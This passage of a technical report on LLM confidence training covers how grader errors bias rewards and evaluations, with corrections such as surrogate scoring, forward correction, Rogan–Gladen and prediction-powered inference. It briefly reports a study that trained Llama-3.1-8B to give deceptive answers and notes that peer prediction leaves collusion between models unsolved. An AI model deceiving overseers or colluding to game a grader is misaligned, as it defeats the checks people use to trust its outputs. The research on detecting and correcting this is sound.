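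An audit of a category with only a dozen training questions therefore can't rule out a grader problem. Writing more questions of the suspect kind and running the grader on the model's right answers to them provides a larger sample. If r were really 0.26, 20 rejections out of 40 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. This takes little work if the questions have short answers that are easy to look up.

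In reinforcement learning, the error rates change as the answers change, so a single audit before training isn't enough. Cai and colleagues keep a running estimate of r, the share of correct answers rejected, for a rule-based checker. At each step, they send a random fraction of the rejected answers to a small language model, then divide the number it accepts by that fraction to estimate the total number of false rejections. If the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and the language model rechecks 40 of the 400 rejected answers and accepts 4, the estimate is 40 false rejections and an r of 40/640, or about 0.06. The method assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the language model is right, but a rising estimate is still a useful warning.

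### Better labels

The simplest correction is to add the wrongly rejected answers from the audit to the reference lists. Answers that the model gives consistently should be added first, because each one changes many verdicts. Someone has to confirm that every addition is correct, or the lists will accumulate the model's misconceptions.

#### A second checker for rejected answers

A developer can also send every rejected answer to a second grader and accept those it judges correct. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for this purpose. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, labelled by two larger language models. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded. It runs only when the rule-based checker has rejected an answer, and using it added about 6 per cent to the training cost.

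The TinyV paper reports training two models for accuracy, with and without TinyV, on 5,000 problems that had produced false rejections. It also introduces HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check.

| Model and grader | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule-based | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
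| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule-based | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

The large gains are on the problems with awkward answers, as expected, and the other differences are small and in both directions. The choice of training problems favoured TinyV, because the rule-based checker had failed on all of them.

Cai and colleagues got a less encouraging result with the same second checker on DeepScaleR, a training set whose answers are mostly easy to verify. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics sets. The forward correction in the last column changes the training update and is explained below.

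| Model | Rule-based checker | With TinyV's verdicts | TinyV used to estimate r, plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Accepting TinyV's verdicts lowered the average for three of the four models. A second checker can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers r and raises a. Adding one helps little when the first checker rarely makes mistakes.

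The second checker's effect on confidence can be calculated in advance. Suppose it wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the right answers that reach it and accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Adding it to the strict grader from earlier (a = 0.05, r = 0.35) lowers r to 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07 and raises a to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145. The best confidence for an answer with p = 0.95 rises from 0.62 to 0.89, which is closer to p, and for one with p = 0.10 it rises from 0.11 to 0.22, which is further from p. For most uses, the improvement outweighs the added error. Neither paper tested the second checker on a model that states its confidence.

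Giving a language-model judge a checked reference answer usually improves the labels more than switching to a larger judge, as tests by Krumdick and colleagues showed.

### A corrected reward

Better labels still contain errors. If the audit has measured the two rates, the developer can change the reward so that the errors cancel on average. The correction replaces the verdict v by

(v − a)/(1 − a − r).

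With the strict grader, an accepted answer then counts as 1.58 instead of 1, and a rejected one as −0.08 instead of 0. The average is 0.65 × 1.58 − 0.35 × 0.08 = 1 for a right answer and 0.05 × 1.58 − 0.95 × 0.08 = 0 for a wrong one, the same values a perfect grader would give.

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this device for training classifiers, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Liu, Wang and Chen carried it over to probability forecasts in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2020). Let S(q, 1) be the score of a stated confidence q when the answer is right and S(q, 0) its score when the answer is wrong. The surrogate score is

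[(1 − a) S(q, 1) − r S(q, 0)]/(1 − a − r) for an accepted answer,

[(1 − r) S(q, 0) − a S(q, 1)]/(1 − a − r) for a rejected one.

For any scoring rule, the corrected score equals, on average, the score that the same confidence would have received against the truth. If the rule is proper, the model scores best on average by stating p, the probability that its answer is correct, instead of g, the probability that the grader marks it correct.

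#### Where to put the corrected verdict

The RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues, v − (q − v)², equals 2qv − q² when the verdict v is 0 or 1, but not when v is a corrected verdict such as 1.58. With the corrected verdict in the short form, the expected reward is 2qp − q², which is highest at q = p, where it equals p², exactly as with a perfect grader. In the long form, the best confidence is still p, but the squared verdict adds a term that changes how much reward the answer itself can get. With the strict grader, the highest expected reward becomes p² − 0.5p − 0.13. An answer with p = 0.5 then gets no more reward than one that is certainly wrong, and an answer with p = 0.25 gets less than either, so training with the long form would teach the model to prefer a certainly wrong answer to one with a 25% chance of being right.

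With the logarithmic score, the surrogate score for an answer the strict grader accepts is 1.58 log q − 0.58 log(1 − q). This grows without limit as q approaches 1, so one accepted answer could outweigh everything else in the batch.

A safer way to get the same optimum is to keep the verdict unchanged and convert the stated confidence before scoring it. The program takes the model's q, computes a + (1 − a − r)q, and scores that number against the verdict. With the strict grader, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.62, which is how often the grader accepts answers that have a 95% chance of being correct. The model's expected reward is highest when it states p, because the conversion turns p into g. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a confidence of 1 on a rejected answer is now 1.05 instead of unlimited. This conversion is the forward correction that Patrini and colleagues described for classifiers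 in 2017. With the Brier score, the part of the reward that depends on q is the same as with the corrected verdict, up to a constant factor.

For a reward with abstention, the developer only has to change the reward for "I don't know". If an accepted answer earns 1 and the model should abstain when p is below 0.5, the right reward for abstaining with the strict grader is 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.35. In the case where the penalty for a wrong answer should be twice the reward for a right one, the reward for abstaining falls from 0.67 to 0.45. The model then scores higher by answering the questions it is sure about, whereas under the uncorrected reward it always scored higher by abstaining.

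#### The price in data and precision

Dividing by 0.60 multiplies the variance of the label by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Compared with a perfect grader's verdict, the variance increases most for answers that are nearly certain. At p = 0.95, the corrected verdict has about 14 times the variance of a perfect grader's. Large training runs can make up for this by using more questions.

An error in the estimated rates is harder to fix, because more training doesn't remove it. Suppose r is 0.35 but the audit puts it at 0.30, which is within the margin of error for an audit of 350 right answers. The trained model would state 0.88 where p is 0.95. If the audit puts r at 0.40, the calculation gives 1.04, so the model would state full confidence. Because overestimating r leads to overconfidence, a cautious developer will use a value at the lower end of the interval.

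Cai and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in accuracy training. They added errors to the verdicts with a = 0.10 and r = 0.20, then gave the corrected-verdict method wrong values for both rates. The method still worked well when the values were too low but got worse when they were too high.

#### What the accuracy results show

Their second method, also called forward correction, needs only r. It multiplies the training update for each reply by r if the grader accepts it and by r − 1 if the grader rejects it. With r = 0.35, the weights are 0.35 and −0.65. They average zero for right answers and −0.60 for wrong ones, so on average training lowers the probability of wrong answers without directly changing that of right ones. In the comparison above, this correction beat using TinyV's verdicts directly in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test set.

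It doesn't carry over to confidence, because the constant a no longer cancels. Knowing r alone is enough only if the grader almost never accepts a wrong answer, as with a strict string match. The corrected verdict is then v/(1 − r).

Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from another change in the corrected runs. Cai and colleagues left out the usual normalisation of rewards within a group because it would cancel both corrections. With a confidence reward, normalisation cancels the correction only partly, because replies in a group state different confidences and the correction changes how they rank.

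#### One rate for everything

Correcting with a single overall error rate fails when the grader's error rates differ between kinds of answer. Suppose that, for the names and phrases in the earlier example, a = 0.05 for both, but r = 0.05 for names and 0.60 for phrases. If the right answers are half names and half phrases, the overall r is 0.325, which is too high for names and too low for phrases.

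| Answer | p | Confidence without correction | Corrected with the overall r | Corrected with its own r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 (capped) | 0.90 |
| Name | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Phrase | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Correcting with the overall error rate makes confidence in the names far too high, although it was almost right before. Confidence in the phrase becomes more accurate but is still lower than confidence in a name that is much less likely to be right. Using a separate error rate for each kind of answer fixes both problems, provided the program can tell the kinds apart and the audit was large enough to measure each rate.

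Cai and colleagues tested a milder version of this, measuring accuracy. They set r to 0.05 for answers in standard formats and 0.45 for the rest, with a = 0.20 throughout, and corrected Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's training as if the rates were constant. Average accuracy was 20.3 per cent before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training, and 31.2 and 31.9 with the two corrections. A rough correction can therefore be enough for accuracy, where a right answer only has to score higher than the wrong ones in its own group. Stated confidence, however, has to be comparable across questions, and the table shows that correcting with an overall rate helps little with that.

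### Softer labels

A binary verdict discards the judge's uncertainty. Yue and Vance's Qwen3.5 judge gave the answer "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct but rejected it at the strictest threshold. If that probability had been used as the label, the best confidence would also have been 0.96.

Any Brier-type reward, written as 2qv − q², can use a number between 0 and 1 for v, such as the judge's probability that the answer is correct. The model then learns to report the average of the judge's probabilities over answers that look alike to it. That average is only as accurate as the judge's probabilities, and the raw probabilities are often too high, as the same judge's leniency at its default threshold suggests.

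A judge can be calibrated overall and still give poor training labels. If it gives every answer the same probability, the model can't learn from those labels to tell right answers from wrong ones. If its probabilities are too low for phrases and too high for names, the model can learn that bias, even if the errors cancel in the total. The audit therefore has to check the judge's calibration within each kind of answer.

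#### Training the judge to state probabilities

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, used a Brier reward to train Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability that one of two answers is better. Gemma agreed with the majority label 87 per cent of the time after training, compared with 79 per cent when it was only prompted to reason and give a probability. With the same total number of labels, 50,000 pairs labelled once gave better results than 5,000 pairs labelled ten times, although the training methods also differed. A developer with a fixed audit budget should probably also check many answers once rather than fewer answers repeatedly.

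The labels in that study came from another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, answering in randomly chosen personas, so the trained judges are calibrated to Gemini's preferences. Using the method for correctness would require audited correctness labels. Otherwise, the trained judges would reproduce the systematic errors of the grader that supplied the labels.

#### Reading the judge's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes with the Brier score to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. The judges compared two answers, and the labels for the correctness tasks came from existing tests with known solutions. The table shows the expected calibration error for two of the judges. The probes' training data included questions like those in the first two rows, but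 none from the other two sets.

| Question set | Judge | Stated confidence | Vote of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Correctness | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

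On RewardBench, where the judges are usually right, the probes were underconfident and did worse than the judges' own statements of confidence. Labels from such a probe would make a trained model underconfident on easy questions. A probe needs about a tenth as much computation as taking ten samples, and its output can be used directly to set the label. If a probe estimates an 80 per cent chance that the verdict is right, the label is 0.8 for an accepted answer and 0.2 for a rejected one.

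A probe is less likely to correct the verdicts themselves. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the gain in accuracy from reading a judge's activations depends on how well surface features such as length predict the human label. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is the correct one, length barely predicted the label, and their best probe reached 54.8 per cent accuracy, against 54.5 per cent for the judges' verdicts averaged over both answer orders. This result and their null result for judges that score one answer at a time suggest that developers can use a probe to estimate how far to trust a correctness grader, but not to make the grader more accurate.

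#### Panels of judges

A plain majority vote didn't protect Yue and Vance's models, because the judges rejected the same answers. A panel can be more useful if the developer uses audited answers to fit a formula that turns the pattern of votes into a probability. The formula can give an unreliable judge little weight, or reverse the vote of one that is usually wrong, so a judge that is right 30 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 per cent. The formula can also include the question's topic, which lets it correct a bias against one category.

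Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared such formulas on four sets of answer pairs, fitting them on half the pairs and testing them on the rest. Using all the judges gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate. On JudgeBench, with 38 judges, the average logarithmic loss was 0.016 using all the judges and 0.019 using the top five. On RewardBench 2, with 174 judges, the losses were 0.006 and 0.013. Without the final recalibration step, dropping the weak judges sometimes gave better probabilities.

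These losses are surprisingly low. A loss of 0.016 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98 per cent, on a set where the 50 judges tested by Mukherjee and Sitaram were right little more than half the time. Losses this low would be hard to get from such votes even with a good formula, so the result needs repeating on single-answer grading before anyone bases a training run on it.

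#### Peer prediction

Unlike all the methods so far, peer prediction needs no audited answers. It scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several models answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The model whose answer was shown scores the natural logarithm of the later probability divided by the earlier one. If its answer raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60, it scores log 3, or 1.10. If its answer lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.10, it scores −0.69. The idea is that someone who knows the truth can also guess the mistakes of those who don't, while someone who doesn't know the truth finds it harder to guess the answers of those who do.

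Qiu and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it on pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on labels from an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. Peer-prediction training made little difference to models that had not been taught to deceive.

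The method has two weaknesses when used for confidence. Its scores are relative, so they can rank answers but can't give the probability that an answer is right. And if the models share a misconception, their wrong answers predict each other very well. The theory shows that no model gains by deceiving when the others are honest, but it doesn't cover honest models that make the same mistake, and the paper leaves the problem of deliberate collusion mostly unsolved.

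Surrogate scoring rules come closer to what confidence training needs. Liu, Wang and Chen score forecasts when nobody knows the outcomes, using other forecasters' reports in place of the grader. They estimate the error rates of those reports by comparing forecasters across many questions, then apply the correction above. The result is an ordinary score for a probability. But the estimate assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the true outcome, and language models' errors usually aren't.

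### Recalibrating the finished model

A developer can also leave training alone and convert the confidences afterwards. This takes a few hundred audited answers from the finished model, since reinforcement learning may have changed what it writes. If the audit gives constant error rates, the conversion is (q − a)/(1 − a − r). Otherwise the developer fits a curve. A common choice has two parameters, s and b:

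log(q′/(1 − q′)) = s × log(q/(1 − q)) + b,

where q′ is the new confidence. The slope s spreads the confidences out or draws them together, and b moves them all up or down. More flexible curves need more data.

As long as the curve rises, the answers keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same. In *Judging with Confidence*, temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, lowered the Gemma judge's expected calibration error from 0.129 to 0.083, slightly below the 0.088 of the judge trained with the Brier reward. The Gemma judge's agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7 per cent because rescaling changed none of its decisions.

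In the example of names and phrases, a model trained on the uncorrected labels states 0.38 both for a phrase with p = 0.95 and for a name with p = 0.37. Any single correction curve must give both the same new number. If the two are equally common, the best choice is 0.66, which looks calibrated overall but is wrong by 29 points for each. A separate curve for each kind would solve this, but it would require a separate audited sample for each and a reliable way to tell which curve a new question needs.

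Recalibration also magnifies small errors. After training with the strict grader, it has to stretch confidences between 0.05 and 0.65 to cover the range from 0 to 1, so random variation of 0.05 in the stated confidence becomes about 0.08. Recalibration can't separate a model's answers if training has left it stating 1.0 for all of them, and it can't help when the model replies "I don't know", because there is no answer to recalibrate.

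If a developer can audit only about 600 answers in total, it makes sense to audit roughly half before training, mainly to look for kinds of correct answer that the grader keeps rejecting, and to fix those labels. The developer can use the remaining audits to adjust the level of the finished model's confidence, since a few hundred answers are enough to do this well. The adjustment has to be tested on answers that weren't used to fit it.

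## Checking trained confidence against the truth

Running the training grader on a trained model's answers to new questions is an easy test, but it can't show how the grader's errors affected the model's confidence, because the model learned to predict that grader's verdicts. For example, a model trained with the strict grader from earlier (a = 0.05, r = 0.35) might state a confidence of 0.62 for a group of answers. The grader accepts 62 per cent of them, so the model looks perfectly calibrated on that group, even though 95 per cent of the answers are right.

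The same test penalises a model that states the true probability that each answer is correct. In the earlier example, where half of the answers have p = 0.95 and half have p = 0.10, such a model has an ECE of 0.17 against the strict grader's verdicts, while one that states the acceptance probabilities has an ECE of 0. A developer who keeps the version with the lower ECE on the grader's verdicts therefore keeps the one whose confidence is less accurate.

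### Correcting each bin

A developer who knows a and r can work back from the share of answers that the grader accepts in a bin, A, to the share that are right:

share right = (A − a)/(1 − a − r).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. The correction uses the same line from p to g as the corrected training reward, but applies it to test results. The table shows three equally full bins from a model trained with the strict grader.

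| Average stated confidence | Accepted by the grader | Share right after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.35 | 35% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 62% | 95% |

The ECE is zero before the correction and 0.16 after it.

The correction works only if a + r is below 1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as a true positive rate higher than the false positive rate.

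The correction also assumes that a and r are the same in every bin, which is much harder to satisfy. Training on the verdicts tends to break this assumption, because the model learns to state low confidence in right answers that the grader usually rejects. Those answers collect in the low bins and raise r there above the average. In the earlier example of names (r = 0.05) and phrases (r = 0.60), correcting with the overall r gives a share right of 130 per cent in the names' bin and 53 per cent in the phrases' bin, where the true share is 95 per cent. A result well above 100 per cent is a warning that the error rates differ, but 53 per cent is plausible and gives no such warning.

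*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring the grader's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the results for each group, and then combining them. This helps if the answers are grouped by the features that affect the grader's errors.

#### How precise the correction is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the corrected share. It allows for chance both in the verdicts and in the audit that measured a and r. For n verdicts, m₁ audited right answers and m₀ audited wrong ones, the 95 per cent margin is approximately

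1.96 √(A(1 − A)/n + s² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − s)² a(1 − a)/m₀) / (1 − a − r),

where s is the corrected share. (Their full version adds small adjustments for small samples.) In a simulation with a = 0.30, r = 0.10, 1,000 verdicts and 200 audited answers, their interval contained the true accuracy about 95 per cent of the time. An interval calculated from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

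The correction's value depends on what the same human effort could achieve directly. Suppose a test has 4,000 answers in ten equal bins, and people audit 580 of them. They can pool all 580 (350 right and 230 wrong answers) to measure the strict grader's a and r, or check 58 answers in each bin and ignore the grader.

| Share right in the bin | Margin with the correction | Margin with 58 audited answers |
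|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±7 points | ±8 points |
| 50% | ±9 points | ±13 points |
| 95% | ±11 points | ±6 points |

The correction is more precise in the middle of the confidence range, but the direct audit is nearly twice as precise in the high-confidence bin, which readers are most likely to rely on. The direct audit also doesn't assume equal error rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a general rule for when using human labels to correct for a judge's errors gives a better estimate of overall accuracy than using those labels directly, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it must grade at least 85 per cent of them correctly before the correction can give a better estimate. With a judge that is 90 per cent accurate, the correction is better when between 17 and 83 per cent of the answers are right. If 95 per cent of the answers are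 right, the judge needs to be about 96 per cent accurate.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, met this condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test set. People's preferences are harder to predict than correctness, so a judge with a good reference answer may do better than these judges did.

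If the developer can influence how many right and wrong answers enter the audit, an uneven split can narrow the interval. For example, if an accurate judge accepts half of all answers and a is four times r, the best audit contains about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues choose the split using a pilot sample of about ten answers of each kind.

### Adjusting with a random audited sample

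Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a judge's score without estimating a or r. It starts with the share of all answers that the judge accepts. It then adds the share that people accept minus the share that the judge accepts in a random sample that people also grade. Suppose a judge accepts 41 per cent of 10,000 answers. In a random 300 of them, the judge accepts 40 per cent and people accept 59 per cent. The estimate is 41 + (59 − 40) = 60 per cent.

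The calculation can also start from people's score of 59 per cent on the sample and add one point, the amount by which the judge's score on all answers exceeds its score on the sample. A version called PPI++ multiplies that point by a weight between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which gives ordinary PPI. The weight depends on how informative the judge is. With the strict grader and 60 per cent of answers right, the best weight is about 0.6, so the estimate is 59.6 per cent.

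Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction. They proved that in large samples PPI is at least as precise as the correction, and more precise unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. In simulations where the judge was right only 60 per cent of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

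They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Human votes were available for a random 10 per cent of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 votes per pair of models. The table gives the average widths of the 90 per cent intervals.

| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

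An interval 0.76 wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. But the judges here were poor, with slopes (1 − a − r) of only 0.14 to 0.46, and the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by that slope, which widens the interval. PPI++ didn't benefit from these judges either. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

#### When the audit comes from other questions

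The proof in favour of PPI assumes that the audited answers are a random sample of the test answers. If they come from elsewhere, the Rogan–Gladen correction can be the better choice. Suppose a developer audited the strict grader on questions where the model is right 80 per cent of the time. The grader accepted 53 per cent, so PPI adds 27 points to the acceptance rate. On a harder test set where the model is right half the time, the grader accepts 35 per cent. PPI then gives 62 per cent, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.35 − 0.05)/0.60, the correct 50 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show this advantage in simulations where a and r stay the same while the accuracy changes.

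This may be why the plain-language summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* calls the PPI approach "often, though not always, more reliable" for the same amount of human labelling.

Bins of stated confidence raise the same difficulty because each bin has a different accuracy. An adjustment measured on all answers together would be wrong for most bins, so PPI needs audited answers from every bin. Rogan–Gladen can use one audit for all bins, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in each, which is doubtful after training on its verdicts. For trained confidence, it is therefore safer to audit a random sample from each bin and combine it with the judge's verdicts using PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is better suited to a quick estimate from an existing audit.

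### What grader errors do to AUROC

Grader errors can also make a developer misjudge how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The formula from Menon and colleagues shows that errors independent of the stated confidence move the measured AUROC towards 0.5, by an amount that depends on the model's accuracy.

| Share of answers right | AUROC on the truth | AUROC on the strict grader's verdicts |
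|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.57 |

When 90 per cent of the answers are right, about three quarters of the answers the grader rejects are right too, so few of the rejected answers are real mistakes that the confidence could detect. Training that raises accuracy can therefore appear to make the confidence ranking worse.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for verdicts flipped at random with probability f: the measured AUROC is (1 − 2f) times the true AUROC, plus f. This agrees with the formula from Menon and colleagues only if half of the answers are right. If 90 per cent are right, f is 0.10 and the true AUROC is 0.80, the simpler formula gives 0.74, but the measured value would be 0.65.

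Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, describe the AUROC under independent errors as "noisy but unbiased", although they add that scores may regress towards 0.5. By the arithmetic above, it is biased in the usual statistical sense, because a larger test set doesn't bring the measured 0.70 any closer to the true 0.80. They also say that independent errors don't favour any method, which is right for methods that score the same set of answers. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 still scores higher than one with 0.75, but the measured gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, so the comparison needs more data. Two trained models, however, give different answers with different accuracy, so independent errors can change the order of their AUROCs.

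Comparing models only on questions where they had the same outcome can limit this problem. For HotpotQA, Luo and colleagues kept only the questions that all three of their trained models got right or all three got wrong. The model trained with the RLCR reward stated an average confidence of 0.45 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones, while the model trained with their ranking reward stated 0.89 and 0.52. Differences in accuracy can't explain that result, but a grader still decided which answers were right.

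#### Errors that follow the confidence

Grader errors that correlate with the stated confidence can change which method ranks first. For example, a test set could contain equal numbers of names with p = 0.60 and phrases with p = 0.95, with the error rates used earlier. One model states these values of p, and another states the grader's acceptance probabilities, 0.59 for names and 0.38 for phrases.

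| Model states | AUROC on the truth | AUROC on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probability | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Acceptance probability | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The better model looks worse than chance when scored against the grader's verdicts. The example is extreme because it has only two kinds of answer, but any confidence trained on a grader's verdicts has some of this advantage when the same grader tests it.

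Santilli and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in published comparisons of ways to measure a model's uncertainty. They tested eight such methods with seven graders, on four question sets and four models, and the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. To find out which graders to trust, they had four people check each of 450 answers. A prompted language-model judge and AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts, agreed best with the people.

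Answer length explained much of the disagreement. One common method multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to get a lower product and count as less certain. The F1 version of ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, tends to mark longer answers as wrong. When both respond to length, the method appears to detect mistakes when it is only detecting long answers. Length alone, used as a measure of uncertainty, was competitive with the other methods under the word-overlap graders but came last under the language-model judges.

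This suggests computing the AUROC of answer length as an easy check on any test of trained confidence. If length predicts the grader's verdicts almost as well as the stated confidence does, but does much worse on audited answers, the grader's errors are inflating length's score. Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges as the graders least biased by length, but warn against using one model as both the judge and part of the uncertainty method, because the two could make the same errors.

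#### Choosing a grader to favour a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the grader after seeing the results. They counted how often each method ranked in the top three, first using an average over several judges and then using whichever grader gave it the best result.

| Measure of uncertainty | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
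|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (average token uncertainty) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between samples) | 12.5% | 33.3% |

Papers use different graders and different cut-offs for word overlap, and a team may keep the set-up in which its own method works without meaning to cheat. Committing to a test grader before training would prevent this.

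Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging reduces the variation due to the choice of judge but can't remove an error that all the judges make. On COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with rules that a program can check exactly, a valid text may look nothing like the reference. Most judges misjudged such texts, and only the largest ones, with an adapted prompt, produced a ranking of the methods that correlated with the exact checker's.

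### Agreement between several judges

Some papers repeat their tests with other judges to show that the result doesn't depend on one grader. In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues graded the answers to the CRAG questions with three large judges from different developers. The table shows the truthfulness scores (percentage right minus percentage wrong).

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma 3 27B |
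|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 37.2 | 35.6 | 39.7 |
| Supervised training with "I don't know" labels | 15.2 | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| Prompting only | 5.3 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 1.4 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Supervised training on the model's own reasoning | −3.7 | −5.0 | −3.1 |

TruthRL leads by about 21 points with every judge, and changing the judge moves any one score by at most 5.3 points. This is good evidence that the lead doesn't come from a quirk of one judge. Whether prompting or ordinary supervised training scores higher depends on the judge, so the table doesn't support ranking those two.

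The table contains no human labels, so it can't rule out errors that all three judges share. High agreement can be a sign of shared errors. If three judges each grade 90 per cent of answers correctly and their errors are independent, all three should agree on about 73 per cent of answers. If an audit confirms the 90 per cent but the judges agree on 95 per cent, they must be making many of the same mistakes. Earlier evidence on correlated errors makes shared mistakes likely. They probably wouldn't erase a 21-point lead in an overall score, but all three judges could miss the loss of a small category of questions.

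### A test protocol

The test should use questions that weren't in the training data, since the model may have memorised the verdicts on those that were. Preparation for the test starts before training, when the developer can still record which questions the model answers correctly.

#### Tracking known answers

The developer samples 32 answers to each test question from the model before confidence training and keeps the questions on which at least 31 answers agree. People then check the agreed answer to each question once against a reliable source. This produces a list of questions the model consistently answers correctly and a shorter list of questions it consistently gets wrong.

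After training, the developer asks the same questions again. People only have to check answers that have changed, so even a long list takes little work to reuse. Confidence should still be close to 1 for known answers and should be low for consistent mistakes. If confidence in known answers falls for only one kind of question, the grader has probably rejected right answers to that kind of question. The developer should compare refusals in the same way. These comparisons could reveal a lost category like the former-state capitals in Yue and Vance's experiments, which overall accuracy didn't reveal.

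A few answers will be on the list by luck, so a second round of sampling before training gives a fairer baseline.

#### Auditing the new answers

The developer then sorts the trained model's answers into five bins by stated confidence and has people audit a random 60 from each. The auditors shouldn't see the stated confidence or, as in the audit before training, any grader's verdict. With 60 answers, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points in a bin where 95 per cent are right and 13 points where half are right. To calculate overall figures, the developer has to weight each bin by its share of all answers.

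Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 in this audit, because the ECE counts chance differences in either direction as errors. The difference between an ECE of 0.03 and one of 0.06 therefore means little.

Comparing the ECE on the audited truth with the ECE on the training grader's verdicts helps to locate the problem. A high ECE on the truth but a low one on the verdicts indicates that the model has learned the grader's errors. If both ECEs are high, training probably hasn't reached its optimum, and better labels alone may not be enough.

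#### A second grader and a breakdown by kind

Three hundred audited answers are too few for a detailed breakdown. With ten kinds of question, each has about 30 answers, and the margin of error can reach 18 percentage points. A second automated grader can check all the answers. It should come from another model family and, if possible, work differently from the training grader. For example, if training used string matching, the second grader could be a judge model that sees the reference answer. For each kind of question, the developer compares the average confidence with the share of answers this grader accepts, and counts the refusals.

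A large gap between confidence and measured accuracy on one kind of question could come from either the model or the second grader, so people should audit more of those answers before drawing a conclusion. The answers on which the two graders disagree are also worth reading. Including some questions whose answers a program can check exactly lets the developer measure both graders' errors without human labels.

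#### Testing the threshold that people will use

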